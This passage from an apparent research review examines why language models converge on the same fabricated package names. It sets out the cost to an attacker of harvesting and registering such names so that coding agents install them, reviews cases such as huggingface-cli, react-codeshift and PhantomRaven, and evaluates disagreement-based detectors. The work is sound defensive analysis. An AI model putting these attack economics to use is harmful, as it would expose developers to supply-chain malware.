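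When each model's answers become less varied, two models can agree more often or less often, depending on whether they have the same most likely answer. Suppose two models each produce one of three false names, with a probability of 40 percent for the most likely name and 30 percent for each of the others. Post-training then raises the most likely name to 80 percent and lowers the others to 10 percent each. If the most likely name is the same for both models, their chance of agreeing rises from 34 to 66 percent. If it differs, their chance of agreeing falls from 33 to 17 percent.

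Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, offer evidence that pretraining determines which metaphors a model favours. They fine-tuned the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general instructions and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the format but used none of the five test topics or the comparisons under study. Even so, the model strongly preferred one comparison for four of the five topics.

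They then added a single metaphor for each topic. Its comparison appeared in 48 to 92 percent of answers when it was already the model's most common one, but in only 1 to 12 percent when it was the sixth most common. A metaphor that likened time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48 percent of its answers.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that post-training can reveal and amplify a shared answer but not introduce one. Their data limit this claim, because an implausible metaphor for time did take hold once the training set contained five to seven copies. Still, the experiment suggests that if several companies' pretrained models already tend to produce the same false package name, each company's post-training could make it more frequent, even if none of the added examples contains it.

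Post-training can also remove false names. On a Python programming test, Karouzos and colleagues found that only 38 percent of the lost diversity came from correct answers becoming less varied, and the rest came from wrong answers disappearing. Neither study measured package names, so it is unclear which effect is stronger for them.

### Models trained on other models' output

Developers often train a new model (the student) on answers from an existing one (the teacher), a practice called distillation. Olmo 3's Think line was trained on answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and its Instruct line on answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, among other sources. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that distillation exposes the student to any training data the teacher repeats in its answers. A false package name in a teacher's code could pass to students at several companies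 in the same way. It could also spread without distillation if people publish the teacher's code online and other companies collect it as training data.

*When Agents Look the Same* (2026) tested the effect of distillation on how models use tools, not on the names they produce. Training a student model on Claude's outputs raised its similarity to Claude by 0.13 on one measure and lowered its similarity to DeepSeek R1, an unrelated model, by 0.05. But on a second measure, the student became more similar to both models, by 0.23 for Claude and 0.20 for DeepSeek R1. Some of the increased similarity to Claude may therefore come from training that would make a student resemble any capable model.

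DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini have the highest overlap in Churilov's data, which could come from distillation, shared training data or similar naming patterns. Churilov says he cannot distinguish the last two, and he draws no conclusion about whether either company used the other's data. Training on other models' output may not always increase shared errors. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) found mixed effects, because such data can make models more alike but can also teach a model things its own data lacked.

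### Shared errors on other tasks

Models also make the same mistakes on tasks unrelated to packages. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time.

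| Task | Wrong answers available | Agreement if choices were random | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false claim | 1 | 100% | 100%, by necessity |
| HELM | 3 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | mostly 9 | 13% | 42% |
| Package name | practically unlimited | almost 0% | unknown |

Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face, after allowing for other factors. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Models with different names may therefore be less independent than they appear.

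Even models that choose independently can give the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If three wrong options attract 60, 30 and 10 percent of each model's errors, two independent models that both err will agree 46 percent of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter baseline than random choice, one that accounted for each model's habit of favouring certain answer positions. GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions that both missed, or 67 percent, compared with an expected 31 percent. However, the baseline didn't account for how tempting each option was, and 15 questions is a very small sample.

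Some apparent shared errors are correct outputs that were counted as wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined the answers of 37 models to a test of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models gave the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of those cases, either the answer key was wrong or the question had more than one correct answer. Churilov's universal list also included names from correct import statements until he removed them.

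Faulty answer keys could also explain part of the higher agreement among accurate models. Suppose 2 percent of a test's questions have a faulty key, and competent models all answer them correctly, so they are all marked wrong for the same answer. These questions make up 5 percent of the shared errors for two models that share errors on 40 percent of the test, but 20 percent for two better models that share errors on only 10 percent.

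Correlated errors are also hard to interpret in forecasting, even though it has no answer options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, versus 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But forecasters who always say 50 percent will make identical errors, so a high correlation can reflect shared caution instead of shared false beliefs.

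In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing shared invention. They had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about concepts that don't exist, and mark one option as correct. Other models, which saw only the question, picked the marked option 54 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance. When the model writing the question first wrote a passage about the concept, the figure rose to 86 percent, even though the answering models never saw the passage.

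Part of this success came from clues in the options. When a question followed a passage, for example, the marked answer was often the longest, although always choosing the longest would not have produced 86 percent. Older models, including one with 20 billion parameters, did little better than chance. The pretrained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as their post-trained versions. Zhou and colleagues therefore suspect that the behaviour comes from the pretraining text, but they could not check because the developers had not released that text.

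None of these results carries over directly to package names. Zhou's models only had to recognise an invention among four options, and Kim's had at most nine wrong answers to choose from. A model that names a package has to produce the whole string itself, and changing one character makes it a different name. Models could therefore agree often on multiple-choice tests but almost never on package names. When they do produce the same false package name, it is much stronger evidence of a common cause than a shared multiple-choice answer, because they are so unlikely to match by chance.

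Open-ended writing is a better comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 70 models to 100 open-ended requests. The average similarity in meaning between two different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, where 1 means identical. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or contamination by AI-generated text as possible reasons, but could not test either.

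*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) showed that those scores overstate the agreement. Even when answers to the same prompt express different ideas, their median similarity is about 0.7, because they share a topic and a format. The original pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remained.

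Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers, and many other comparisons each appeared far less often. The false package names show a similar pattern, with a few that every model repeats and many that are rare. But answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and people compared time to a river long before language models existed. Models that make this comparison may be repeating a familiar phrase, so the result supports shared text as a cause more than independent invention.

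### Observations that would separate the causes

Researchers could run several of the missing tests with Olmo 3, because its training text is public. They could collect the false package names that it shares with other companies' models and search that text for them. If a name appears there as a module, an informal label or a package in another language, the models may have copied it. If it doesn't appear, they more likely followed a naming rule. Researchers would also have to search for plausible names that models don't produce, because a preliminary analysis by Fortier and colleagues found that frequency in the training text did not by itself predict which answers models converge on.

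To isolate naming rules, researchers could invent a software project and ask several models how to install it. No training text could contain the package's name, so any agreement would have to come from the request and from rules the models share. Changing one word of the project's description at a time would show which words the models use to form the name. To test whether a gap in the training text caused a false name, researchers could compare versions of a model trained before and after a real project became well known. If the gap was the cause, the later version should produce the false name much less often.

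Comparing Olmo 3's saved versions on the same programming prompts would show the effect of post-training. The useful measure is how often each version gives the same false name as another company's model, because one model's answers can become less varied without matching another model's more often. The pretrained version is harder to test because it needs example answers in the prompt to respond usefully, and Fortier and colleagues found that prompting alone can make a pretrained model's answers converge.

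To test whether distillation passes on false package names, researchers could train two copies of one pretrained model on the same teacher's code, correcting the false names in only one copy's training set. If only the uncorrected copy produced the teacher's false names, they must have come through the training data. If both copies did, the names probably came from the pretrained model. Outsiders cannot run these tests on most commercial models because the companies publish neither the training text nor the intermediate versions.

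## What consistency is worth to an attacker, and what has happened so far

However a false package name comes to recur, an attacker gains nothing until somebody installs the package behind it. Suppose developers send language models R requests a month to which a particular false name is a possible answer. Model i handles a share s_i of those requests and gives the name with probability p_i, and whoever receives the name, a developer or an agent, installs it with probability c_i. Then

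expected installs per month = R × Σ_i s_i p_i c_i

A name that one model often repeats has a single high p_i. If several models produce the same name, it adds several terms to the sum, which together can outweigh one high p_i. The table compares two such names across five models, first with requests split equally among the models and then with one model handling 60 percent of them.

| Name | Probability | Requests reached, equal use | Requests reached, first model has 60% |
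|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first model gives it | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| All five models give it | 20% each | 20% | 20% |

If all the models are used equally, the shared name appears in twice as many responses as the one-model name, although no model gives it more than a fifth of the time. The one-model name appears in more responses once its model handles over 40 percent of the requests.

The number of relevant requests can matter more than either kind of consistency. A name that appears in every answer to a question that 100 people ask each month gets 100 mentions a month, while a name that appears in 1 percent of answers to a question that 100,000 people ask gets 1,000. Repetition tests measure only the probability that a name appears in an answer, so they can't show which name gets more mentions.

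Two of the factors are largely unknown. Only the AI companies know how many developers ask about each topic, and Churilov didn't measure how often people install the packages that models name. Churilov's universal names each appeared about once in 7,700 answers. If developers sent the same five models a million requests a month with the same mix of topics, each name would get about 130 mentions a month. If one recipient in ten installed it, which is a guess, that would lead to 13 installs.

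### What it costs to find the names

If a model gives a name with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent queries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 50 percent chance of hallucinating a particular name each time it is queried, an attacker has about a 97 percent chance of seeing that name within five queries. If the chance per query is 1 percent, the attacker needs about 299 queries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. For rare names, the number of queries needed for a 95 percent chance is roughly 3/p, where p is the probability that the name appears in a single query.

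Churilov estimates that his whole sweep cost about $1,160 in model fees, or half a cent per query. At that price, repeating a single prompt is cheap:

| Chance of the name per answer | Queries for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | $0.03 |
| 20% | 14 | $0.08 |
| 10% | 29 | $0.16 |
| 1% | 299 | $1.61 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $16 |

Most of the expense lies in finding the right prompts, since the great majority produce no false name. Churilov's sweep cost about 51 cents for each distinct false name it found, or $11 for each universal name. A name is also easier to find when models share it. If all five models give a name a fifth of the time, asking each model once has a 67 percent chance of revealing it. The chance is only 50 percent for a name that one model gives half the time and the others never give.

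A defender pays the same price per query as an attacker but needs to find many more names. Suppose 100 false names each have a 50 percent chance of appearing in answer to their own prompt. With one query per prompt, an attacker finds about 50 names, which is more than enough. With five, a defender finds about 97 and misses three that an attacker could still find. The defender needs 11 queries per prompt to have a 95 percent chance of finding all 100.

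The names that a defender misses tend to be rare. If a model produces a name with probability p each time it is given a prompt, a defender who runs that prompt n times misses the name with probability (1 − p)^n. Users then receive it with probability p, so the remaining exposure averages p(1 − p)^n, which is largest when p is 1/(n + 1). This average can't exceed 6.7 percent of the relevant requests after five queries, or 0.4 percent after 100. The limit applies to each name separately, and only for prompts the defender has tried, because repeating those prompts can't reveal a name that appears only in answer to a different one.

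Registering a name adds almost nothing to an attacker's costs because uploads are free, so the attacker doesn't have to work out first which names are the most persistent. But when Churilov sent his original list of 127 universal names to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket in April 2026, they found that outsiders could register only 53 of them, 41 on PyPI and 12 on npm. He has not repeated the count for the corrected list.

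### The huggingface-cli test

Lanyado's 2024 study included the best-known test of whether a recurring false name attracts real installs. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, distributes its command-line tool, huggingface-cli, in a package called huggingface_hub. Models repeatedly told users to install a package named huggingface-cli, which did not exist. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under that name to PyPI in December 2023, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024).

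Lanyado reports that the package received more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months. To gauge how many downloads came from automated scanners, he also published a package with a nonsense name that nobody would install on purpose. He does not give that package's download count or explain how he used it to adjust the total. Slashdot's *AI Hallucinated a Dependency* quotes The Register's figure of more than 15,000 authentic downloads. Neither account explains the difference.

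Even the lower figure may not represent thousands of developers. npm's operator wrote in *numeric precision matters*, a 2014 explanation of the registry's statistics, that it counts every package file it delivers. The total includes downloads by mirrors (servers that duplicate the registry), by robots that download every package for analysis, and by build servers, which reinstall a project's packages whenever they rebuild it. Build servers can inflate PyPI counts in the same way. Lanyado's 30,000 downloads average about 333 a day, which ten projects could produce if each rebuilt about 33 times a day. Malware in the package would still have reached those ten projects, but that is a much smaller breach than 30,000 infected developers.

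It is also unclear how many of the downloads began with a language model. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, points out that some could have come from bad advice on forums or from users' own mistakes. Someone who knows the tool as huggingface-cli could easily guess that the package has the same name. By February 2024, the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, an Alibaba research project, also told readers to install the false package, so anyone who followed them added to the download count without consulting a model.

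Those instructions are better evidence than the download total. The package contained nothing useful, yet Alibaba's project recommended it and one of Hugging Face's own projects called it. An attacker who had registered the name first could have reached users of both projects.

### A name that spread by copying

In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, describes finding a false package name that had spread without any model having to repeat it. He was searching npm and GitHub for install commands that referred to unpublished packages. One name, react-codeshift, looks like a blend of two real tools for updating JavaScript code, jscodeshift and react-codemod. It had spread to 237 GitHub repositories by 14 January 2026, when he claimed the name on npm with a harmless placeholder.

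All 237 repositories traced back to one commit (a saved set of changes) from 17 October 2025. It added 47 agent skills that a language model had written, and at least two of them told agents to run the nonexistent package. About 100 of the other repositories were copies that kept the file in its original place. One user had copied it into more than 30 projects, and someone had translated it into Japanese.

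The name may have come from a model that would never produce it again. The probability in the formula now depends on the document rather than the model, as it did with the faulty llms.txt files. Asking models the same questions repeatedly would be a poor way to find such names, but Eriksen found this one by searching public files. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* reports that AI tools were recommending the package and that it spread to the 237 repositories after Eriksen registered it, whereas Eriksen says the repositories already contained the name before it was registered.

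Eriksen's download figures also show how much of a new package's traffic is automatic. The placeholder had about 74 downloads on the day he published it, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. He says that unused packages normally get 60 to 100 downloads from mirrors and scanners on the first day and none afterwards. On that basis, about 86 percent of the downloads in the first six days were automatic, leaving 12 that might have been real.

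Eriksen attributes those 12 downloads to agents following the skills. That is plausible, but a download count doesn't identify what made each download, and some could have come from people or late scanners. At the same pace, the package would get about 72 such downloads a month. That would be too few for a criminal trying to infect as many machines as possible, but plenty for somebody who needs a single developer's credentials to get into a company.

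### Malicious packages with plausible names

PhantomRaven is the most prominent campaign labeled slopsquatting. In October 2025, Koi Security reported 126 npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads in total. The packages looked harmless but made npm fetch more code from an outside server during installation. Koi said this code stole access tokens and other credentials, and that the attacker had chosen the package names to exploit language models' hallucinations.

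Both claims have weakened since. Misal and Raj (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, traced 88 more packages to the same operator. They found that the code collected email addresses, system details and information about build services, but apparently no passwords or other secrets. The operator told Endor that the project was research to show companies their weaknesses, and Endor softened its wording. Misal and Raj still objected that the packages collected more data than a test required, gave no sign of being research and came from more than 50 disposable accounts.

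Koi published no model output to support its claim about hallucinations. Many of the PhantomRaven names, like unused-imports, are those of real plugins without their usual prefix. Developers may use the same short names, because ESLint and Babel, the tools these plugins extend, accept them in configuration files. Other names match companies' private packages, which suggests dependency confusion. Koi does not describe testing its claim by asking several models for these plugins and counting how often they gave the false names.

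The 86,000 downloads are no more conclusive. They average about 683 per package, roughly nine times the first-day traffic of Eriksen's placeholder, react-codeshift. Tenable's *Download pumping* explains that mirrors, scanners and analysis bots fetch new versions automatically, and that attackers publish many harmless versions to push up the count. If each release drew as much automatic traffic as the placeholder, nine releases per package would account for the total. Koi says it found other packages that depended on PhantomRaven ones, so some developers evidently used them, but it offers no evidence that they did so because of AI advice.

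Reports on a larger campaign in August 2026 show how loosely people use the term "slopsquatting". OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* uses it in the title, but the text says only that the names appear to be slopsquatted or randomly generated. *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages*, from the software security company Sonatype, covers the same campaign without mentioning hallucinations. Sonatype found that many of the names combined a few fixed terms with other words, which an attacker can do with a short script. Neither report shows that a model produced the names.

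Criminals later registered some of the web domains that Unit 42's models had fabricated. These cases come closer to the theory, although criminals were inventing plausible addresses for well-known brands long before language models.

### Whether fabricated names attract registrations

Churilov started with package names that models were known to have invented and checked whether anyone had since registered them. Of the 2,282 distinct false names the models he tested produced in April 2026, 25 (about 1.1 percent) had become real packages by 7 November, 22 on PyPI and three on npm.

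One of the three on npm had contained malware. The registry had already removed it and left a placeholder, and the malware record was dated after Churilov's tests. This is the strongest case so far of malware appearing under a false package name after a model produced that name. It doesn't show that the attacker got the name from a model, or that anyone installed the package on a model's advice.

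Among the other registrations, one was an empty package whose publisher described it as a name reservation, and another was empty when Churilov examined it. He did not inspect the other 22, so they could be malware, ordinary software or researchers' placeholders. He also had no comparison group of equally plausible names that models had not produced. Developers would have chosen some of these names anyway, so the 1.1 percent doesn't measure how many registrations the models caused.

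On 30 April 2026, the day after he had privately reported the universal names, he accidentally put the full list in a public repository, where it stayed until November. An archived copy was downloaded 20 times. This let him test whether publishing the names affected their registration. Before checking any registrations, he wrote down a plan to compare the exposed names with the 128 names that exactly four of the five models had produced, which had never been public. He matched the two groups on the names' frequency and length.

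| Comparison | Published names registered | Unpublished names registered |
|---|---|---|
| Matched groups | 0 of 87 | 2 of 101 (2.0%) |
| All fabricated names | 1 of 104 (1.0%) | 24 of 2,178 (1.1%) |

The published names were registered at a rate 2.0 percentage points lower than the matched names, whereas the rate should be higher if publication attracts attackers. With so few registrations, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.50). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 6.9 points lower for the published names to 2.5 points higher.

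The test could detect only a very large effect. Churilov calculates that the registration rate would have had to rise from 1 percent to about 10.5 percent for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. If publication had doubled the rate from 1 to 2 percent, there would still have been a 17 percent chance of no registrations among the 87 names. The upper limit of 2.5 points was also partly due to chance. If nobody had registered the two unpublished names, the same method would have given a limit of about 4.2 points.

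PyPI's rules may have made the effect even harder to see. Outsiders could register only 41 of the 109 Python names on the original universal list. If the same share applied to the 76 Python names in the matched group, only about 29 were ever available. The unpublished names may have faced similar restrictions, but nobody has checked. PyPI and Socket had also received the universal names before the leak, so any action they took to protect those names would have lowered the published group's rate.

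Churilov printed 13 of the published names in his paper, and the other 91 appeared only in the leaked list. The only name that anybody registered was one of the 13. This might suggest that a paper attracts more attention than a file in a repository, but one registration is far too little to establish that (p = 0.13), and the registered package was empty.

Churilov also found at least 23 names in the models' output, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, that had already hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. He calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting because models still suggest them. The 13 npm names pose little immediate danger because the registry now holds each one with a placeholder. These cases don't show that the original attackers were using models. They may have been typosquatters exploiting people's mistakes, some of which models may well repeat because they are trained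 on people's writing.

### How serious the threat is

Koi Security described PhantomRaven's methods, including slopsquatting, as "active exploitation techniques affecting thousands of developers right now". Churilov is more cautious about past attacks but considers the threat economically viable, because finding false names costs little, registering them is free and a popular one can bring in steady installs. The tests on agents strengthen this view because they involve no human who might notice a mistake. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the attacks in those tests as a scalable way to infect machines.

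There is much less evidence of actual attacks. Researchers planted the packages in the huggingface-cli and react-codeshift cases, and Eriksen writes that "nobody got pwned" in his. Koi's account of PhantomRaven doesn't establish where the package names came from. Three years after Lanyado's first demonstration, none of these sources documents a victim who installed malware because a model had invented the package's name.

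Everyday use may also produce fewer false names than the experiments do. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, checked a month of logs from his own coding agents. They proposed 121 install commands for 34 different packages, and the only name missing from the registries was a private tool he had written. But if each of the 34 names had an independent 4 percent chance of being fabricated, there would be a 25 percent chance of finding none. His check also couldn't detect a false name that somebody had already registered.

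The universal names are a better test of whether attackers are working at scale. Anyone who asks the leading models a wide range of programming questions should find many of these names, since all five of Churilov's models produced them. An attacker could have collected and registered the available ones for little more than the cost of the queries. In about six months, somebody registered only one of the 104, and that package was empty. Even allowing for names that PyPI would refuse, this suggests that few if any attackers were systematically collecting false names from these models. Attackers may find it easier to generate names with a script, as in the August campaign, or to imitate popular packages.

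Successful attacks could still have gone unnoticed. A registry records that someone downloaded a package but not why they chose it, and the conversation with the model usually stays on the developer's computer or the AI company's servers. Investigators who find malware under a plausible name often won't be able to tell whether a model invented the name or someone mistyped it. The researchers who registered names from faulty llms.txt files partly solved this problem by recording which program had started each installation. Those records, combined with the agent's conversation log, could show whether the model had invented the name or copied it from a document.

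## Finding fabrications by comparing answers

Searching the registry exposes a false package name only until somebody registers it. After that, the model's own answers may still provide a warning. If a model names a different package each time it gets the same question, it is probably guessing. Some detectors therefore sample one model several times and treat disagreement as a warning, and others also use a second model.

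### Scoring disagreement

The best-known detector of this kind uses semantic entropy, which measures how widely a set of answers spreads over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and sorted them into groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If a share p_k of the answers falls into group k, the semantic entropy is

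H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

The score is zero when all ten answers mean the same thing and about 2.30 when all ten differ. This version, which *HalluScan* (2026) also uses, only counts answers, so it works with any chatbot. Another version weights each answer by its probability, which many commercial services do not reveal.

Suppose four developers each ask a model which package to install for a different task, and a detector samples ten answers to each question:

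| The ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Six false names, given 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times | 1.70 |
| One false name, given ten times | 0 |
| One real name, given ten times | 0 |
| Two real names, given 6 and 4 times | 0.67 |

A detector that warns at any score above 1 catches the fabrication that varies between answers, but it treats the repeated false name as certain. No threshold can separate that name from the repeated real name, because their scores are identical. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would only add a false alarm for the developer who had two suitable packages to choose from.

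Package names also need stricter grouping than ordinary answers. A language model may group two names that differ by one letter as the same answer, but they refer to different packages, so the detector should compare the exact names.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and task, mostly trivia, science and general-knowledge questions. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, and the three alternatives they tried scored between 0.69 and 0.70.

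They designed the method for only one kind of error, which they call confabulation: an answer that is wrong and also arbitrary, so that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong, for example because its training text contained a common misconception. (The terminology is unsettled. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for almost the opposite, an error that survives every rewording of the question.)

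### Errors that repeat

Systematic errors are common enough to matter. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when Llama 3 8B answered questions from a reading-comprehension dataset ten times each, about 12 percent of its hallucinations were identical every time. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that when all of a model's sampled answers to a question agreed, the answer was wrong nearly half the time in some datasets.

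False package names may repeat even more often. In the ten-rerun test, 43 percent of them reappeared every time, although the test tracked only one name in each answer.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harder errors are to detect when a model repeats them. It counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers had the same meaning as the model's greedy answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. In most cases it did worse than chance on the self-consistent errors, because they had almost no entropy while some of the correct answers varied a little.

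This failure follows almost directly from the definition, which selects errors that show no disagreement. But other detectors also did worse on these errors, including one that prompted the model to label its answer true or false and one that used the model's internal activations. Self-consistent errors may also make up a larger share of all errors as models grow. In nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the errors that varied became much rarer with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

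A model can repeat an error even when it is capable of giving the right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collected trivia questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then changed the instructions around each question and looked for new mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Such changes led models to answer between 3 and 14 percent of these questions incorrectly.

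Simhi and colleagues then measured how certain the models were of these wrong answers, using semantic entropy and two measures based on token probabilities. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model, the questions and the measure, 9 to 43 percent of the hallucinations still counted as certain. With semantic entropy, the figures on the two sets of questions were 11 and 20 percent for Mistral 7B, and 23 and 31 percent for its instruction-tuned version.

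The certain hallucinations were also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. On one set of questions, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, the Jaccard similarity between the certain hallucinations under two kinds of prompt averaged 0.13 to 0.27, depending on the model. Random samples of the same number of hallucinations scored 0.04 to 0.10. This comparison covers only which questions a model got wrong, so the model may have given different false answers to the same question under the two prompts.

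Temperature also affects the score. Simhi and colleagues normally sampled at a temperature of 1, but when they repeated the semantic-entropy test on Mistral models at 0.5, more of the hallucinations counted as certain. This is because a lower temperature shifts probability toward the most likely answer, which reduces the entropy. In the earlier example of three names with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at T = 1, the entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.85 at T = 0.5 and to 0.31 at T = 0.2, although the model is the same. With greedy decoding, practically every answer scores zero, right or wrong. A detector therefore has to sample at a temperature high enough for the alternatives to appear, even if the developer's coding tool runs at a lower one.

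When a more capable model gives the same answer repeatedly, that is not necessarily better evidence that the answer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini answered difficult multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. At least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77 percent of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62 percent of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36 percent of those. Some of this agreement probably came from a preference for certain answer positions, which has no equivalent in package names.

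Reasoning also appears to make errors more repetitive. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning step can be switched on or off without changing the model. He sampled each problem eight times and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. If n of the answers are wrong and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, that chance is

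C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

On a set of 500 mathematics problems, switching reasoning on raised the average from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. The average rose in all ten comparisons, which covered five sets of problems. The models also made far fewer errors with reasoning on, but comparing answers would expose a smaller share of those errors. If package names behave like the answers to these problems, reasoning will make a model's false names more repeatable.

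### Asking a second model

A second model helps if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

The second model doesn't have to answer the question itself. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had it read the first model's answer and measured how improbable it found each token. If the second model gives the n tokens of the answer probabilities of q_1 to q_n, its surprise, known as perplexity, is

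exp(−(1/n) Σ_t ln q_t)

A four-token package name has a perplexity of 20 if the second model gives each token a 5 percent chance, but only 1.1 if it gives each a 90 percent chance. On a broad multiple-choice test, the second model's perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. But on trivia questions with supporting text, Qwen2.5 7B's perplexity on Llama 3 8B's answers had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.89 for Llama's own perplexity.

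The method should work well on a false name that only the first model tends to produce. It should fail on a false name that both models would produce for the same task, because the second model would also assign it a high probability.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept the same false claim. Let p1 and p2 be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Then

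false agreement = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1))·√(p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance if the errors were unrelated. The second is the extra overlap that comes from the models tending to fail on the same claims. If one model accepts 10 percent of false claims and the other 5 percent, the formula gives:

| Error correlation | Both accept the false claim | Share of the better model's errors that the other exposes |
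|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 0% |

The correlation can't exceed 0.69 here because the models have different error rates. At 0.69, the worse model accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, so comparing the two exposes none of the better model's errors. Even at a correlation of 0.3, the models agree on false claims five times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

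People often recommend choosing the second model from a different family, in the hope that its errors will be less correlated. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models from five families, with five sets of true and false claims. For this comparison, they used probes rather than the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. One kind compares the average activations for true and false claims, and the other uses logistic regression.

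| Probe | Models in the pair | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Averages | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Choosing a model from a different family lowered the correlation with both probes but hardly changed false agreement, which rose slightly with the logistic probe. This was partly because two of the families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, false agreement measured with the first probe still fell by only about one percentage point. The correlation term shrank from 4.9 to 3.8 points, but the chance overlap, which depends only on the error rates, stayed at about 5 points.

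False agreement varied far more than this between individual pairs, from 0.5 to 29 percent. Anyone choosing a second model would therefore learn more by measuring the overlap for a particular pair than by checking which company made each model.

Tan and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. They built a detector that combined the activations of Qwen2.5 7B with those of a second model, and tested it on self-consistent errors in answers to science questions. Using a second model from a different family instead of the Qwen family raised the AUROC by about 0.01. Using a second model with 70 or 72 billion parameters instead of 3 billion raised it by about 0.03.

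If two models both accept a claim and its opposite, they must share an error, even if we have no answer key to show which claim is false. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions accounted for 30 to 78 percent of the false agreement in written answers, depending on the claims. The rest included cases in which both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which can't be distinguished from correct agreement without an answer key.

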